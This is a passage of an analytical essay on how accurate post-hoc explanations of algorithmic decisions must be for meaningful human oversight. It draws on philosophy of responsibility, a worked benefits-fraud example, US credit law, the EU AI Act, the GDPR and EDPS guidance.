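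But a good justification can conceal a bad reason. Robbins describes a chess player who makes the best available move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should take his advice on the next one. Similarly, an algorithm might correctly identify a dangerous criminal because of his race. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent kidney algorithm that lowers a patient's chances because the patient drives a red sports car, and they say that learning of this rule would destroy trust in the algorithm. An opaque algorithm could contain the same rule, and the hospital could still find respectable reasons for many of the placements it affected.

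The problem is worst where more than one decision would be acceptable. Suppose the law school has to choose between a woman with better grades and a man with a better test score, and could defend either choice. If its model always chooses the man in such cases, every decision has a justification, but the model is discriminating against women. An auditor who reads the justifications one at a time will find nothing wrong. She would have to test the model or compare many of its decisions to find the pattern.

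## What does meaningful human control require of an explanation?

Testing an AI system and justifying its decisions do not settle who is responsible for its mistakes. If the designers could not foresee a mistake and the users could not prevent it, it may be unfair to blame any of them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where such a gap would mean that nobody is held responsible for a death. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers have since applied the idea to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. The core idea is that people should stay in control of these systems and so remain morally responsible for what the systems do.

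### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase "meaningful human control" into a theory with two conditions. They adapted an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to the review *Human-controllable AI* (2025), that account requires that the way a person makes decisions responds to moral reasons, and that the person understands and accepts this way of making decisions.

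The tracking condition is that a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury column moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven express tracking through statements about what would happen in other circumstances. For a model that flags benefit claims for suspected fraud, the statements might be:

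if the claimant had undeclared earnings, the model would flag the claim

if she had none, it would not

Neither statement mentions an explanation, and a thermometer tracks the temperature without giving one. But *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the condition as requiring a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably responsive" to the reasons. That requires evidence that the statements are true, and an explanation is one source of evidence. But a false attribution can make the model seem to respond to a reason it ignores, and an omission can hide its response to something it should ignore. An approximate explanation can still be good enough if its errors concern only factors that nobody objects to. Anyone who can run the model can also test the two statements directly by changing the earnings and seeing whether the flag disappears.

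The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises an automated vehicle without knowing the traffic rules, and so lacks this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), require "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person", however intelligent the system is.

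This understanding can be general, so tracing does not obviously require an explanation of every decision. It can also be approximate, since people understand most machines only roughly. But if an agency relies on explanation software, that software is part of the system, and a proper technical understanding includes knowing how often the explanations are wrong. If a manager approves a model because the explanations never mention birthplace, but the model does use it, she has approved a different system from the one she is running. The known-error requirement therefore follows from tracing, at least for errors large enough to matter. The weak point is that only one person needs this understanding, and that person could be a developer whom the overseer has never met.

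### Three explanations of a fraud flag

Suppose a benefits agency's model flags 1,000 claims a month. An officer reads an explanation of each flag, then either lifts the flag or suspends the claimant's payments. The model receives each claimant's birthplace with the rest of the file, although agency policy forbids counting it against anyone. In 200 of the 1,000 cases, the model would not have flagged the claim if the claimant had been born in the country.

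The officer might have any of three kinds of explanation:

- Faithful explanations report the birthplace in all 200 cases.
- Approximate explanations with a known error leave it out in 20 of the 200. The agency has tested the software and told the officer that it misses one case in ten.
- Approximate explanations with an unknown error leave it out in the same 20 cases, but nobody has tested the software.

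The model fails to track the right reasons whichever explanation the officer reads. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the tracking condition to the people and the AI together, so the officer can make up for the model's failure. She can lift all 200 improper flags if she has faithful explanations and acts on them, though people in experiments often fail to act on what they read. With either kind of approximate explanation, 20 people a month lose their payments because of where they were born.

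Knowing the error rate helps these 20 people only if somebody acts on it. For example, the agency could change the birthplace on each of the 820 flags whose explanations do not mention it, then run the model again. The 20 improper flags would disappear. An agency that had never tested its software would have no particular reason to do this.

Whether 20 improper suspensions in 1,000 cases amount to a loss of control depends on whether control comes in degrees, and *Epistemic Control* notes that the 2018 account is unclear on this. It is more reasonable to say that the agency's control decreases as more of its decisions respond to the wrong reasons than to say that a single improper suspension destroys it. If one were enough, hardly any public office would have control, with or without AI.

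Tracing gives a different result from tracking. If an agency tests its software, someone there understands what the explanations leave out, even if the agency does nothing about it. An agency that deliberately counted birthplace against people could fully satisfy the tracing condition, because its managers would understand and endorse what the model did. They would be responsible for it, but the system would not track the right reasons.

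### Whose reasons?

Benefits officers, managers and legislators may want different things from the same system. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by their distance from the action. Proximal reasons are close to it in time and narrow in content, such as a driver's intention to brake now. More distant reasons are broader, such as wanting to get home or to respect the law. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, describes how researchers apply this ordering to partly automated driving. They distinguish moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons, and the car's behaviour should fit all of them. If a driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should change lanes in a way she considers smooth.

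In the benefits office, the officer's proximal reason for suspending a payment might be that the claimant has hidden a job. More distant reasons include paying people what the law entitles them to and treating them equally. An explanation of one flag can show whether the model responded to the hidden job. It can also show that birthplace played a part. But the agency has to compare many flags to know whether it treats people equally. As in other audits, scattered errors matter less for that comparison than for a single suspension.

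*Anticipatory Human Oversight* also reports a later argument that a system should track normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, and not only the reasons that motivate its user. An officer with a monthly target may want flags that she can process quickly. A model that catered to this preference would track her motives without being under meaningful control. Asking officers whether the explanations satisfy them is therefore a poor test. Researchers who evaluate control over automated driving have started to combine self-reports with other evidence. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of drivers' behaviour, since either could be misleading alone.

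### Four properties to design for

Critics say that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that its two conditions are hard to apply, because it is unclear who the relevant person is or how a system should recognise a moral reason. They propose four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have.

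One requirement of meaningful human control is an explicit boundary around what the system ought to do, as well as what it can do. The agency's model can use birthplace, but the boundary should exclude it. If birthplace contributed to a flag and the explanation omits it, the flag will wrongly seem to fall inside the boundary. Engineers can enforce some boundaries directly. For example, the agency could remove birthplace from the inputs, though the model might then infer it from other details. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect moral boundaries to stay blurred, so people still have to judge whether the system has crossed them.

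People and AI also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. In one of the paper's examples, an employer uses AI to score recorded job interviews, and the employer and the candidates may define competence differently from each other and from what the system measures. The same could happen with fraud. If the agency trained its model on past overpayments, many of which were honest mistakes, the model predicts overpayment rather than fraud. An officer who reads a completely faithful explanation of a high "fraud risk" may still conclude that the claimant is dishonest, because an explanation can be faithful to the model without making clear what the model predicts. Conversely, an officer who knows that her explanations miss one improper flag in ten understands the system better than one who assumes that they are complete.

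The next property limits how much responsibility an organisation can place on somebody:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to do, and should have authority only over what she is able to do. The officer has the authority to lift any flag, but her ability to find the improper ones depends on the explanations, the time she has and any other checks she can use. If the software hides birthplace in 20 cases and she cannot run the model herself, she cannot find those cases through the explanations. The agency then has to give her another way to find them or accept responsibility for them itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make a similar point about a hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations.

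Finally, they want explicit links between the system's actions and the people behind them. With a forward link, anyone making a morally important decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. With a backward link, investigators can readily identify the human decisions that led to a harmful outcome. They acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

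Explaining why the model flagged a claim does not provide the backward link. Even a faithful explanation that lists birthplace as a factor does not show who included birthplace in the data, who bought the explanation software, or who decided not to test it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log such decisions. These logs must also be accurate, but that is a separate requirement from the faithfulness of the explanation.

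### What the officer needs to know

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether somebody understands the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the person who has to oversee it. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as the same thing and assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

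- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not give her any.
- Epistemic access means that she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation, including whether a risk is present and what would reduce it.
- Self-control means that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
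- Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have every other qualification and use his power to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. They summarise their account in a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

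Sterz and colleagues' account allows approximate explanations. They say that an overseer does not need perfect knowledge and may even be ignorant of some aspects of the situation, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. How much she needs to know depends on the context. They describe effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much effectiveness each context requires, so their account does not specify how accurate explanations must be.

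It does show which errors matter. When the software omits birthplace, the officer does not know that there is a risk to reduce. She has the power to lift the flag and intends to prevent discrimination, but she sees no reason to act. A false attribution can instead misdirect her. Suppose the software attributes the flag to a mismatch in the claimant's bank records, when the model really relied on an employer's tax return. She checks the bank records, finds them in order, and lifts a flag that was justified. Errors about minor factors do not reduce her epistemic access if they would not change what she does.

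An unknown error rate can also undermine an officer's knowledge when the explanation is right. Suppose the explanation cites undeclared earnings but not birthplace. If the software misses one in ten of the 200 improper flags, the chance that birthplace was decisive is 20 in 820, or about 2 per cent. If it misses six in ten, the chance is 120 in 920, or about 13 per cent. If the software is untested, the officer cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth, since the explanation would be the same in either case.

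A reliabilist could reply that if the software is in fact reliable, the officer does know the reason for the flag, even if she doesn't know that the software is reliable. This is a defensible view of knowledge, but it is little help to a benefits agency, which cannot show that its officers have epistemic access until somebody has tested the software.

Explanations can damage the other conditions too. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may leave an output alone if she can't justify changing it. An officer who suspects prejudice but reads only about undeclared earnings has nothing to write in that report. Sterz and colleagues also say that a high risk score can make people notice mainly the information that agrees with it. One remedy is to have the officer judge the file before she sees the score. It would make sense to hold back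 an explanation that lists evidence of fraud until then as well.

### Who is responsible for a wrongful suspension?

The three conditions for moral responsibility give different answers for the three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Improper suspensions a month | Who is responsible for them |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None, if the officer lifts every flag based on birthplace | The officer, if she ignores the explanation despite having the time and authority to act on it |
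| Approximate, known error | 20, unless somebody finds them by other means | The managers who accept the remaining risk, and the officer if she skips extra checks they have given her |
| Approximate, unknown error | 20, without anyone knowing | The managers who put untested software into use |

If the agency knows about an error and acts on it, it can keep a large degree of control. If the error is unknown, the officer loses control over the 20 cases that the software hides. She also cannot show that she controls the others, though her name may still be on the suspension letter.

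Even if responsibility requires knowledge, the managers can't avoid it by never testing the software. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access by what people know about their own decision, and the managers knew that nobody had tested the software when they decided whether to use it. They may not be responsible for each suspension in the way that someone who intended it would be, but they are responsible for taking the risk. The forward link that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose would make this responsibility explicit when the managers decide.

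Responsibility is harder to assign when testing would not have helped. Suppose the model reconstructs birthplace from a combination of details that no one thought to examine, even though the agency ran every reasonable test. In that case, nobody knew enough to prevent the suspensions. Either there is a responsibility gap, or the managers were wrong to let a model whose reasons they could not examine put people's income at risk. Limiting the model's role would prevent only some of these cases.

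### Oversight rules without a standard

Rules that require human oversight rarely define what counts as enough. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of these seven gives a standard for deciding whether human input is meaningful in a particular case.

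The documents suggest three components of meaningful human control. The overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Green argues that each component either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to achieve. Several documents recommend explanations to help the overseer understand the algorithm, but in the studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. In some studies, explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, in one case even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

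Green also sees a contradiction in the job itself. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one. This is a strong objection to relying on the benefits officer to spot which claimants are innocent. It is a weaker objection to relying on her to spot improper reasons, because she doesn't have to predict fraud better than the model to see that birthplace should not count. A faithful explanation could help her spot such reasons, although the evidence that people use explanations well is poor.

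His other main objection is that oversight rules protect the wrong people, because they make a doubtful algorithm seem safe to adopt and then shift the blame for its mistakes onto frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it just a "second opinion" when people objected. A benefits agency could blame its officer in the same way. Explanations would make this easier, since the agency could say that she had seen the reasons for every flag, even if nobody had checked whether they were the real ones.

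Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green does not set a standard for explanations, but an agency that relied on them for oversight could hardly provide this evidence without testing how often the explanations misled its officers.

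Other critics find the phrase itself too vague. Green cites Rebecca Crootof, who observed in 2016 that meaningful human control was a popular principle for weapons but that there was no consensus on what it involved. Robbins argued in 2023 that the term has many meanings. In the benefits case, if a developer has measured the software's error rate but has not told the officers, the tracing condition may be met, because one person understands the system, while the officers still lack epistemic access. Under a rule that requires only the authority to disagree, the agency would pass even if nobody had measured the error. The agency could therefore claim to have meaningful control by choosing the most convenient definition.

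Sterz and colleagues reply that some vagueness is deliberate, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This is a fair defence of a general definition, but each agency still has to make the definition specific before anyone can check whether the agency complies. They also read the evidence less pessimistically than Green does. They cite cases in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, and they cite conformal prediction, in which a system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. In certain tasks, people who chose from such a set made more accurate decisions. The guarantee covers the answers and not the reasons behind them, but the result shows that a known error rate can help people make decisions. Green accepts that better designs may help, such as making people reach a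 preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that part of the confusion arises because people don't separate control from oversight. In their usage, control operates before or during a system's use to prevent failures, while oversight happens afterwards or at the policy level to detect, correct or deter them. Some forms of oversight can prevent harm, but only by triggering control. For example, an alert about unusual behaviour can prevent harm only if somebody can stop the system.

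By these definitions, the benefits officer exercises control when she reviews a flag before payments stop, while an auditor who examines last year's suspensions exercises oversight. Manheim and Homewood admit that the distinction depends on where an organisation draws the boundary of the system. For example, a factory could describe its quality inspectors as part of the production system or as outside reviewers of it. Manheim and Homewood want the organisation to state its choice and explain how the arrangement achieves its purpose.

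For control, the explanation of this flag must be accurate enough, and available soon enough, for the officer to prevent a wrongful suspension. For oversight, an auditor can collect explanations over months, test a sample and correct for known errors. But oversight is an adequate substitute only where the agency can undo the harm. It can repay money it withheld by mistake, but it may not be able to give an evicted family its home back.

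Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures indispensable, and they list explainability among the tools that can help people understand a system well enough to detect them. They compare such tools to a speedometer, which gives drivers a better idea of their speed than their own senses do. The comparison suggests a modest standard of accuracy, because a speedometer is useful without being exact. But it would be dangerous if it sometimes showed half the real speed and drivers didn't know when or how often.

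They conclude that meaningful supervision is not always possible, and that having a human in the loop does not prove that supervision is meaningful. Some systems act too fast, and some produce results that even their developers do not understand well enough to review in real time. An organisation should have to make a case that its methods are sufficient for the risk. The documentation they propose records when each method works, how it can fail and how it will be reviewed. The benefits agency would have to list omitted birthplaces as a possible failure. If it had not estimated how often these omissions occurred, a reviewer could see that its case was incomplete.

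### Designing the oversight

Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed these problems at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They adopted the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed the results into a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risks sufficiently. Their definition is broader than Manheim and Homewood's because it includes real-time intervention.

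Their framework divides oversight into layers. Someone like the benefits officer monitors individual outputs and can override them. At the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. At the compliance layer, officials enforce laws and contracts. This partly answers Green, because the person monitoring individual outputs no longer has to do all the oversight. Developers can measure how often the explanations omit birthplace, tell the officer, and change the model or the software. But when oversight is divided, people can also leave the work to each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers.

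To monitor a system well, an overseer must get the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Training and better screen design can help with the last two, but an officer cannot notice a birthplace that the software has left out. For that, the agency needs another source of information, such as the automatic rerun of each flag with the birthplace changed. Gaube and colleagues treat explanations as one source among several, along with logs, alerts, uncertainty estimates and comparisons with outside benchmarks. They acknowledge that explanations do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and make scapegoats of overseers.

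Langer and colleagues report proposals for testing whether oversight works. Evaluators could compare designs by measuring how well overseers detect wrong outputs, what they know about the model, how long it takes to resolve a problem and how heavy their mental workload is. In the benefits office, evaluators could plant flags that depend on birthplace and record how many the officer lifts with each kind of explanation. This would measure how explanation errors affect her decisions, which testing the software alone cannot do.

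Even then, somebody has to decide how many missed flags are acceptable. Langer and colleagues conclude that setting any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment that legal criteria alone cannot supply. An agency that finds 20 improper suspensions a month has to weigh them against the cost of further checks and the fraud it would miss without the model. The people who lose their income have a strong claim to a say in that decision.

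## What accuracy does the law demand of explanations?

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give accurate reasons for the refusal. European law requires explanations to be "meaningful" or to help an overseer interpret an output, so how accurate they must be is more open to dispute.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age, and entitles anyone refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of the regulation.

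Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of that interpretation on refusal notices, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The rule also puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. If a lender refused someone because of the age of her car, the notice must give that reason even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

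A notice can be faithful without being very informative. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She can check whether the lender has the right date, but she would not learn how many more years she needs.

The reasons that count as principal depend partly on how the lender selects them. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allows any other that produces substantially similar results. In both methods, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average, then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender scores four factors, requires 78 points in total,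 and gives two reasons in each notice.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 18 |
| Debts | 15 | 25 | 10 | 26 | 11 |
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | 8 | 22 | 12 |
| Time at address | 5 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 9 |

The notice lists credit history under both averages, along with debts under the first and income under the second. The CFPB accepts both methods, although each leaves out a factor that is a main reason under the other.

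Both methods also assume that every factor has its own points. This is true of a traditional scorecard but not of a neural network. When factors interact, as in the earlier credit example, there is more than one way to divide their joint effect. The lender could use SHAP to calculate a substitute for the points, but without a scorecard result for comparison, it would have no obvious way to show that the two were "substantially similar". The rule against naming unscored factors is also weak when a model uses hundreds of inputs, since almost any reason the lender might give will be among them, so the accuracy of the explanation depends largely on the rule against omitting a principal reason.

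The same standard applies to people. If a loan officer makes the decision herself, the reasons must relate to the factors she actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If a score is borderline and an officer then refuses the application, the notice must include reasons from both the score and the officer's review. On paper, at least, US credit law doesn't have the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticize.

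The reasons must also explain the decision itself. A lender that uses a credit score to refuse an applicant must disclose the main factors that lowered the score, usually up to four. But the CFPB does not accept those factors as the reasons for the refusal, because the lender may have refused the applicant for something else.

Under Regulation B, a faulty notice is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error, which the regulation defines as a mechanical, electronic or clerical error. The lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. A printing fault would qualify. A lender would find it harder to excuse an explanation method that regularly omitted the same factor, especially if it had never tested the method. The regulation sets no acceptable error rate for notices, and lenders do not have to tell applicants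 how often their notices are wrong.

### The CFPB's circular on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the law does not allow a lender to use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB also concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

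In an endnote, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is the closest that any US guidance described here comes to requiring that an explanation's error be known. But the CFPB did not specify a test or a maximum error, and it did not ask lenders to disclose the result of the validation.

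A lender could test its notices by changing one factor at a time and rerunning the model. This test assumes that a principal reason is one that, if corrected, would help the applicant most.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed a simpler kind of inaccuracy by warning lenders using AI not to rely on the common reasons for refusal listed in Regulation B's sample forms if the real reason was not among them. The appendix containing the forms already warned against ticking the closest reason available.

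On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with 66 other guidance documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB attributed the withdrawal to a general policy of not issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' conclusions. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final because the CFPB was still reviewing which documents to keep.

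Lenders therefore no longer have an explicit instruction to validate their approximations. The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation still require them to give accurate reasons, and a lender that has never tested its explanation software risks violating that requirement.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. It left the rules on refusal notices unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the changes. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing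 Alliance has sued to overturn it.

The change makes the accuracy of notices more important. Suppose a model refuses far more women than men. Under the old rule, applicants could base a claim on this difference, and the lender could defend itself by showing a business need that it could not meet in a less harmful way. Under the new rule, applicants have to prove that the lender intentionally treated women differently or intentionally used a neutral-looking factor as a proxy for sex. A notice that names the factor the model relied on may help them prove this, but an inaccurate notice could hide the evidence. As NCLC points out, applicants can still bring claims based on unequal results under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws.

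A second rule, issued in May 2026, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. Regulators could have compared those reasons across many decisions to look for discrimination.

### What the EU's AI Act requires for overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, such as a bank or benefits agency, which uses it.

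Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and complete. Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Under Article 14, the overseer must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for her own tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

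Neither article expressly requires explanations to be faithful. A loan officer arguably interprets an output correctly if she knows that "30" means a 30 per cent chance of default within a year, even if she doesn't know what produced the figure. But if the provider gives her a tool that explains the figure, and the tool lists the wrong factors, she will probably misinterpret the figure. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, and if one comes with the system, its errors are arguably among the limitations she has to understand. On that reading, the Act contains a known-error requirement, though a provider could argue that "limitations" refers only to the system's decisions.

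Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state the accuracy of a system's outputs, and the metrics used, in the instructions. It does not require this for explanations. A provider could therefore tell a benefits agency how often the model is right about fraud but not how often its explanations leave out a claimant's birthplace.

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the model flags a claimant and an officer then suspends her benefits, the agency would have to tell her about both the flag and the officer's reasons.

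The article does not use the word "accurate", but legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A false explanation can hardly do that. If the model relied on birthplace and the agency cites undeclared earnings, the claimant will collect payslips instead of complaining about discrimination. We can therefore strongly infer that explanations must be faithful, but the article does not specify how much simplification is acceptable.

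Many of these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed duties. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which under the original timetable applied from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether anyone can rely on it before the other duties begin.

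### A meaningful explanation under the GDPR

People in the EU already have a right to some explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in a 2017 article that it did not.

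In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result.

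The word "actually" makes this close to an express requirement of faithfulness. The company would not meet it by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the credit assessment. But the Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The company must therefore simplify, and with a complex model that usually means approximating. The Court did not say how far the simplified account may depart from the model, or whether the company must disclose any departure.

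The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation like this can be exactly true and still leave out a factor such as her postcode.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed a more demanding test. He thought the information should let the person verify that it was accurate and that the method and criteria were consistent with the result and had led to it. The Court's formal answer does not include this test. Under that answer, companies that refuse to explain because of trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

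This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor on oversight

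The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives advice on making oversight work in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The document expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is not binding, but it indicates what a European regulator expects of an overseer.

The EDPS takes its definition of oversight from Sterz and colleagues but ties it more closely to results. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By this definition, people in the used-car experiment did not provide meaningful oversight, even if they read the explanations carefully, because they were less accurate with an AI's help than the AI was alone.

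The EDPS wants systems to give overseers confidence scores for their outputs and a clear rationale for how they reached each decision, so that an operator can judge whether the underlying logic is sound. The operator can do this only if the rationale is faithful, which the recommendation assumes without stating. As in the AI Act, the measure of reliability applies to the output. In this part of its advice, the EDPS does not ask for a confidence score for the rationale.

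The paper also lists assumptions that make oversight look more reliable than it is. One is that automation does not influence human judgment. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Another is that a decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers decided what to do with each suspect, but they frequently followed the rating.

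The EDPS concludes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating by itself. If a loan officer nearly always confirms a model's refusals, for example, the bank would have to assume that the model is making the decisions. It could not count her approval as a check on whether the stated reasons were true.

### Does any rule set a number?

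None of these rules specifies how often an explanation may be wrong, or by how much.

| Rule | Who the explanation is for | Must it be faithful? | What happens to error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The refused applicant | Yes, expressly | Some inadvertent errors are excused; lenders need not disclose an error rate |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The deployer and the overseer | By inference | No limit; overseers must understand the system's limitations |
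| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | By inference | No limit or express duty to disclose |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the decision is about | Yes, as the Court reads it | No limit or express duty to disclose |
| EDPS paper (not binding) | The overseer | By inference | Confidence scores for outputs only |

Technical standards are more likely than laws to set an accuracy figure, because they can specify both a test and the required result. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification published in 2025, covers the explainability of AI systems. Its stated purpose is to describe explanation methods and the aims they suit, so it helps readers choose a method but does not set a test that a method can pass or fail.

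The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the AI Act, including one on transparency and human oversight. If the EU formally adopts such a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. If the standard set a maximum error for explanations, that limit would have considerable legal weight, although providers could still show compliance in other ways. But the limit would mean little unless the standard also specified how to measure faithfulness, because existing measures can give conflicting results.

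### Do post-hoc explanations comply in name only?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that post-hoc explanations fail to deliver what people want from laws like these. They identify three faults:

- The explanations are not unique. Someone who plans her next application around one list of factors might have received a different list for the same decision.
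- They are not sincere. The software produces reasons that may not underlie the decision, and Babic and Cohen call such methods "insincere-by-design".
- They come after the fact. Blaming someone for a decision usually requires knowing what motivated it, and a reason constructed afterwards may not reveal that.

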